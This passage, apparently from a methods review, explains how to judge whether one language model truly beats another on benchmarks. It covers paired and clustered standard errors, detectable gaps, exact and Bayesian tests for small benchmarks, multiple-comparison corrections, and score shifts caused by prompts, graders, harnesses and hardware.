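The squared difference between the two models' scores is 1 on questions where they disagree and 0 otherwise, so its average is the disagreement rate. The variance is that rate minus the square of the gap. Leaving out the small subtraction slightly overestimates the variance, which makes the plan conservative. With 500 questions, the smallest detectable gap is at most 4.0 points at 10% disagreement and 2.8 points at 5%. Detecting a 3-point gap at 10% disagreement takes 871 questions.

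The rate is hard to know in advance. Zhuang and colleagues assumed 5% and 10% because they had not kept the scores for individual questions, so they could not settle their one borderline case, a small model that lost 3.2 points after compression. That loss lies between the bounds for those two rates. Measured rates vary widely. For the Llama model with the compressed cache, the rate roughly doubled when the model wrote out its answers. For rival models, Wang's rule suggests a rate of about 25% when both score around 50% and about 9% when both score around 90%.

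Zhuang and colleagues recommend writing down an assumed rate before the run and calculating a 95% interval for the actual rate afterwards. If the upper end of that interval is above the assumed rate, the planner should recalculate the detectable gap using the upper end.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) used measured disagreement rates to compare methods for answering questions about long videos. Adding evidence changed the results on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a 3.0-point gain from it was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames.

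*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages, applies the formula to its own leaderboard. It uses a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among them is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items. Two systems that disagreed on a quarter of those would need to be 34 points apart for the gap to be detectable, so the benchmark does not rank systems by language.

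## Judging a claim that one model beats another

Readers of a published comparison usually know less than the people who ran it, and Miller gives an example from the reader's position. A company wants a model for coding and mathematical work, and it has scores for two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on MATH (mathematical reasoning), HumanEval (Python programming) and MGSM (grade-school math in ten languages). Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three, and its leads are slightly wider than Galleon's lead on the third.

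| | MATH | HumanEval | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,000 | 164 | 2,500 |
| Galleon | 65.5% | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| Dreadnought | 63.0% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| Galleon's lead, in points | 2.5 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| z-score from the totals alone | 2.6 | −0.8 | −2.3 |
| z-score with pairing, and clustering on MGSM | 3.7 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Miller's 95% interval for the lead | 1.2 to 3.8 | −7.2 to 1.0 | −6.1 to 0.7 |

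Galleon's lead on MATH is significant with or without pairing. Dreadnought's lead on MGSM is not significant once the analyst treats the ten translations of each problem as one cluster, which nearly doubles each model's standard error. Without clustering, the lead looks significant, and pairing makes it look even more so, with a z-score of −2.8. HumanEval's 164 questions are too few to tell whether a 3-point gap is real.

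Miller gives Dreadnought's HumanEval score first as 87.7% and then as 86.7%, and only the second matches the 3.1-point gap. Correcting the paired standard error to 2.6 points widens the HumanEval interval to between −8.3 and 2.1 points.

The data favor Galleon for problems like those in MATH but don't settle which model is better for coding. Miller goes too far when he says a careful analyst would tend toward "the opposite conclusion" from a reader who had picked Dreadnought. The intervals include a Dreadnought lead of 7 points on HumanEval and 6 on MGSM, both larger than any Galleon lead in the MATH interval. If the company gave the three benchmarks equal weight, Dreadnought would be ahead by 1.1 points on average, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.9.

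Two undecided results are not evidence that the models are equal. To show that the models are close enough to treat as equal, an analyst has to choose a gap too small to matter, say 2 points, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies within 2 points of zero.

### Working from the totals

Often a reader has only the two overall scores and the number of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that SWE-bench and Tau-bench, two benchmarks for AI agents, report scores without intervals. The reader can still run an unpaired test, which is conservative if the models' scores are positively correlated and the questions are independent. MGSM's questions are not independent, so the test finds a significant lead there that is no longer significant once the standard errors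 are clustered.

Wang's rule of thumb, that the paired standard error is about the same as a single model's standard error, gives a second estimate. On 500 tasks with scores around 80%, a single model's standard error is 1.8 points. A lead must then be about 3.5 points to be significant, compared with 5.0 in the unpaired test. A lead of 6 points is significant in both tests. A lead of 4 points is probably more than chance, but confirming that requires both models' scores on each question.

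SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and developers often announce gains of 2 or 3 points on it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the benchmark's tasks from three models. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so they warn that gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

Even when error bars are reported, they don't settle whether one model beats another. Suppose two models have the same standard error and their bars just touch. The table shows what that means for the usual kinds of bar.

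| Bars that just touch | p-value, unpaired | p-value, paired, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each way | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% confidence intervals | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant, and two bars of one standard error can be separate even when it isn't. Readers therefore first need to know which kind of bar a chart shows. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that Scale AI labels its bars only as a "range" and that Anthropic describes some of its bars as "bootstrap sampling within problems," without giving a confidence level. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, was the only developer or evaluator Arawjo found using clearly labeled 95% intervals.

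Anthropic's wording suggests that its error bars cover answer noise but not question noise. Messing found that the published errors for MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 also leave out question noise, and reflect only how much results vary when a model repeats the same tasks. OpenAI, which resamples attempts at each problem, acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals." Messing advises treating such intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

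Total scores alone can settle some comparisons between models but not others. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper introducing a Python library for comparing evaluation results, reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models from a table in Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. The models scored between 69.4% and 89.9% on the 14,042 questions. Chandrahas ran unpaired tests, which need only the totals, on all 36 pairs and corrected for multiple comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

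Those three gaps failed narrowly, and only because of the correction. Without it, each is significant even in an unpaired analysis, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, all three would easily pass a paired analysis even after correction. Chandrahas therefore says a paired analysis would leave at most three gaps undecided. That holds if the questions are independent and the models took the test under the same conditions, but it isn't clear from Meta's table whether the conditions were the same.

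### Small benchmarks

With few questions, even a paired interval can be misleading. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and disagree on five, all of which model A gets right. A leads by 5 points with a paired standard error of 2.2, so the z-score is 2.3 and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. But if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all five would favor the same one 1 time in 16, so the exact p-value is 0.0625. Under the exact test, a result with five or fewer disagreements can't be significant at the 5% level, while six are enough if they all favor the same model.

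*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives an extreme case. It compares models before and after additional training, using 100 questions per language, and the paired standard errors are between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. With 100 right-or-wrong scores, the ratio can be as low as 18% only if the two versions disagree on at most one question. The interval is then very narrow, even though the scores give almost no information about which version is better.

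Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals are wrong by simulating benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each experiment they drew 100 sets of true values, and for each set they generated 200 datasets of each size. For the paired comparisons they drew each model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 100%, along with a correlation that was usually positive. They generated right-or-wrong answers from these values and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true gap. On the smaller benchmarks, the standard paired interval contained the gap much less often than its stated confidence level, as did the interval from the bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the questions.

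Their alternative is Bayesian. A program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each by how well it predicts the observed answers. It then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the weighted gaps between the two accuracies. At every size, these intervals contained the true gap about as often as the stated confidence level implies. The method also gives the probability that A is better, which a p-value does not.

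The Bayesian intervals did well partly because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same assumptions that the Bayesian method starts with. Under those conditions, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. When they reran the experiments with data that violated the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better.

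They reply to the objection that the standard formula works well when its conditions hold by saying that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough. The Bayesian method takes almost no computation compared with running the models, and it does no harm on large benchmarks. That is a good reason to use it for 50 questions, but it would hardly change the MATH result above.

The choice of method can still decide a borderline case. In the example with five disagreements, the exact test does not find a significant difference. But a simple Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every win rate on disagreements as equally plausible, gives A a 98.4% chance of being better. A reader can reasonably conclude that A is probably better, and that five questions provide little evidence of how much better.

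Some authors already report small comparisons this way. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compares several models with GPT-6 Sol on specialty exam questions and diagnostic cases. For each comparison it gives the paired difference, a 95% interval and an exact McNemar p-value corrected for the number of comparisons. It also warns that a significant result can depend on a few questions.

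### Rankings of many models

Testing every pair of models on a leaderboard makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 simulations. With six independent tests, this would happen 26% of the time, but these tests overlap because each model appears in three of them.

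The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation it reduced the rate of false winners to 4%. Holm's method, which Chandrahas used, is a less strict version. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

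In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six real models, pairing by question left the number of significant differences at five, but either correction cut it to three. One of those three, Mistral-7B-v0.1's 3.8-point lead over Yi-6B, was not significant under a mixed-effects model, where its p-value was 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Because two defensible methods give different results, that lead should not count as settled.

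Pairing did help with the broader question of whether the six models differ at all. A test that accounted for which question each score came from gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for the same test without that information. Mandujano Reyes recommends running such an overall test before comparing pairs of models.

A reader who picks the most striking gap on a leaderboard needs the correction, because they have in effect compared every pair of models. A company that decided in advance to compare its current model with one possible replacement is making only one comparison and does not need it.

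Leaderboards rarely make paired comparisons easy. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page covers 142 submissions, each with its own 95% interval, and the intervals of the top ten overlap heavily. Wang explains that a single fixed-width bar per model can't show how certain every comparison is, because two versions of one model may differ by a precisely known amount while the difference between either of them and a rival is much less certain.

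*MathArena* (2025), a leaderboard based on recent math competitions, takes a better approach by using a paired permutation test to give each model a range of possible ranks. The test repeatedly swaps two models' scores on randomly chosen problems and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

Entries ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are the hardest to tell apart. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examined 26 entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks and at least five attempts at each. After treating attempts at the same task as a cluster, it found that 24 of the 25 gaps between adjacent entries could be explained by noise. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the intervals half as wide.

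Across all 325 pairs, though, 77% differed significantly after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. The post calls the other 23% "statistically equivalent," but those comparisons are only undecided, like the one between Galleon and Dreadnought on HumanEval. Kotawala found something similar on an older leaderboard, where paired tests left 11 of 40 rankings unresolved.

### Different prompts, graders and software

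All these calculations assume that both models were tested on the same questions under the same conditions. A benchmark score also depends on the wording of the prompt, on the grader if another model marks the answers, and on the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step. A prompt that raises both models' scores by 3 points doesn't change the difference between them, but one that raises only model A's score by 3 points shifts the difference by 3 points in A's favor. The paired standard error doesn't reveal this shift, because A had the advantage of the same prompt on every question.

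More questions don't help either. Messing had models judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one prompt, nominal 95% intervals contained the average result across all the judges and prompts less often with 2,000 comparisons (only 78% of the time) than with 100. As the sample grew, the interval narrowed around that one judge's opinion.

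How much this matters depends on the benchmark. In Messing's test of 141 answers on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences related to the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance. On multiple-choice MMLU, which needs no judge, prompt wording accounted for less than 3%, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. These figures are for single scores. A paired comparison cancels any judge leniency that applies equally to both models.

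Messing examined the gaps between models working as agents, using 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models with six harnesses. The leaderboard's own intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing allowed for some models suiting some harnesses better than others, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlap is a weak test of whether two models differ. But changing the harness typically moves a model's score by 3.5 points relative to the other models, which moves the gap between two models by about 4.9 points. Even if the benchmark had unlimited tasks, a lead measured with one harness would need to be nearly 10 points for a reader to expect it to hold with another.

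That larger error matters only to someone who wants to generalize to other harnesses. A company that will use the same harness as the benchmark can rely on the ordinary paired interval. But a comparison between A in one harness and B in another can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. The LessWrong post found that Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 15 points across four harnesses, while ranks 5 to 13 on the leaderboard spanned only 5 points. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching harnesses while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agent a larger budget for each task closed the gap, so much of the effect came from time limits.

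Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Such limits can also favor one model over another. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages, which fails when memory is tight, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed.

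Anthropic advises skepticism about leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until the developers document and match their setups. Matching setups is necessary, but 3 points is still a low threshold for a benchmark of 89 tasks.

The tasks can also change between two published scores. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of those 89 tasks. Fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks and fixed 19 more. Anyone comparing scores from different versions should use only the tasks that stayed the same.

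### What a claim should report

Miller asks developers to publish the number of questions and clusters, each model's score with its standard error, and, for each pair of models, the difference, its paired standard error, the 95% interval and the score correlation. The problems above add a few items:

- the number of disagreements in each direction, with an exact p-value if there are few;
- the number of answers per question, and whether the error covers the choice of questions or only repeated runs;
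- the number of models and pairs compared, and any correction for them;
- the benchmark version, prompt, grader, harness, time limit and hardware for each model;
- the question scores themselves, which let a reader check the comparison or pair the model with a different rival.
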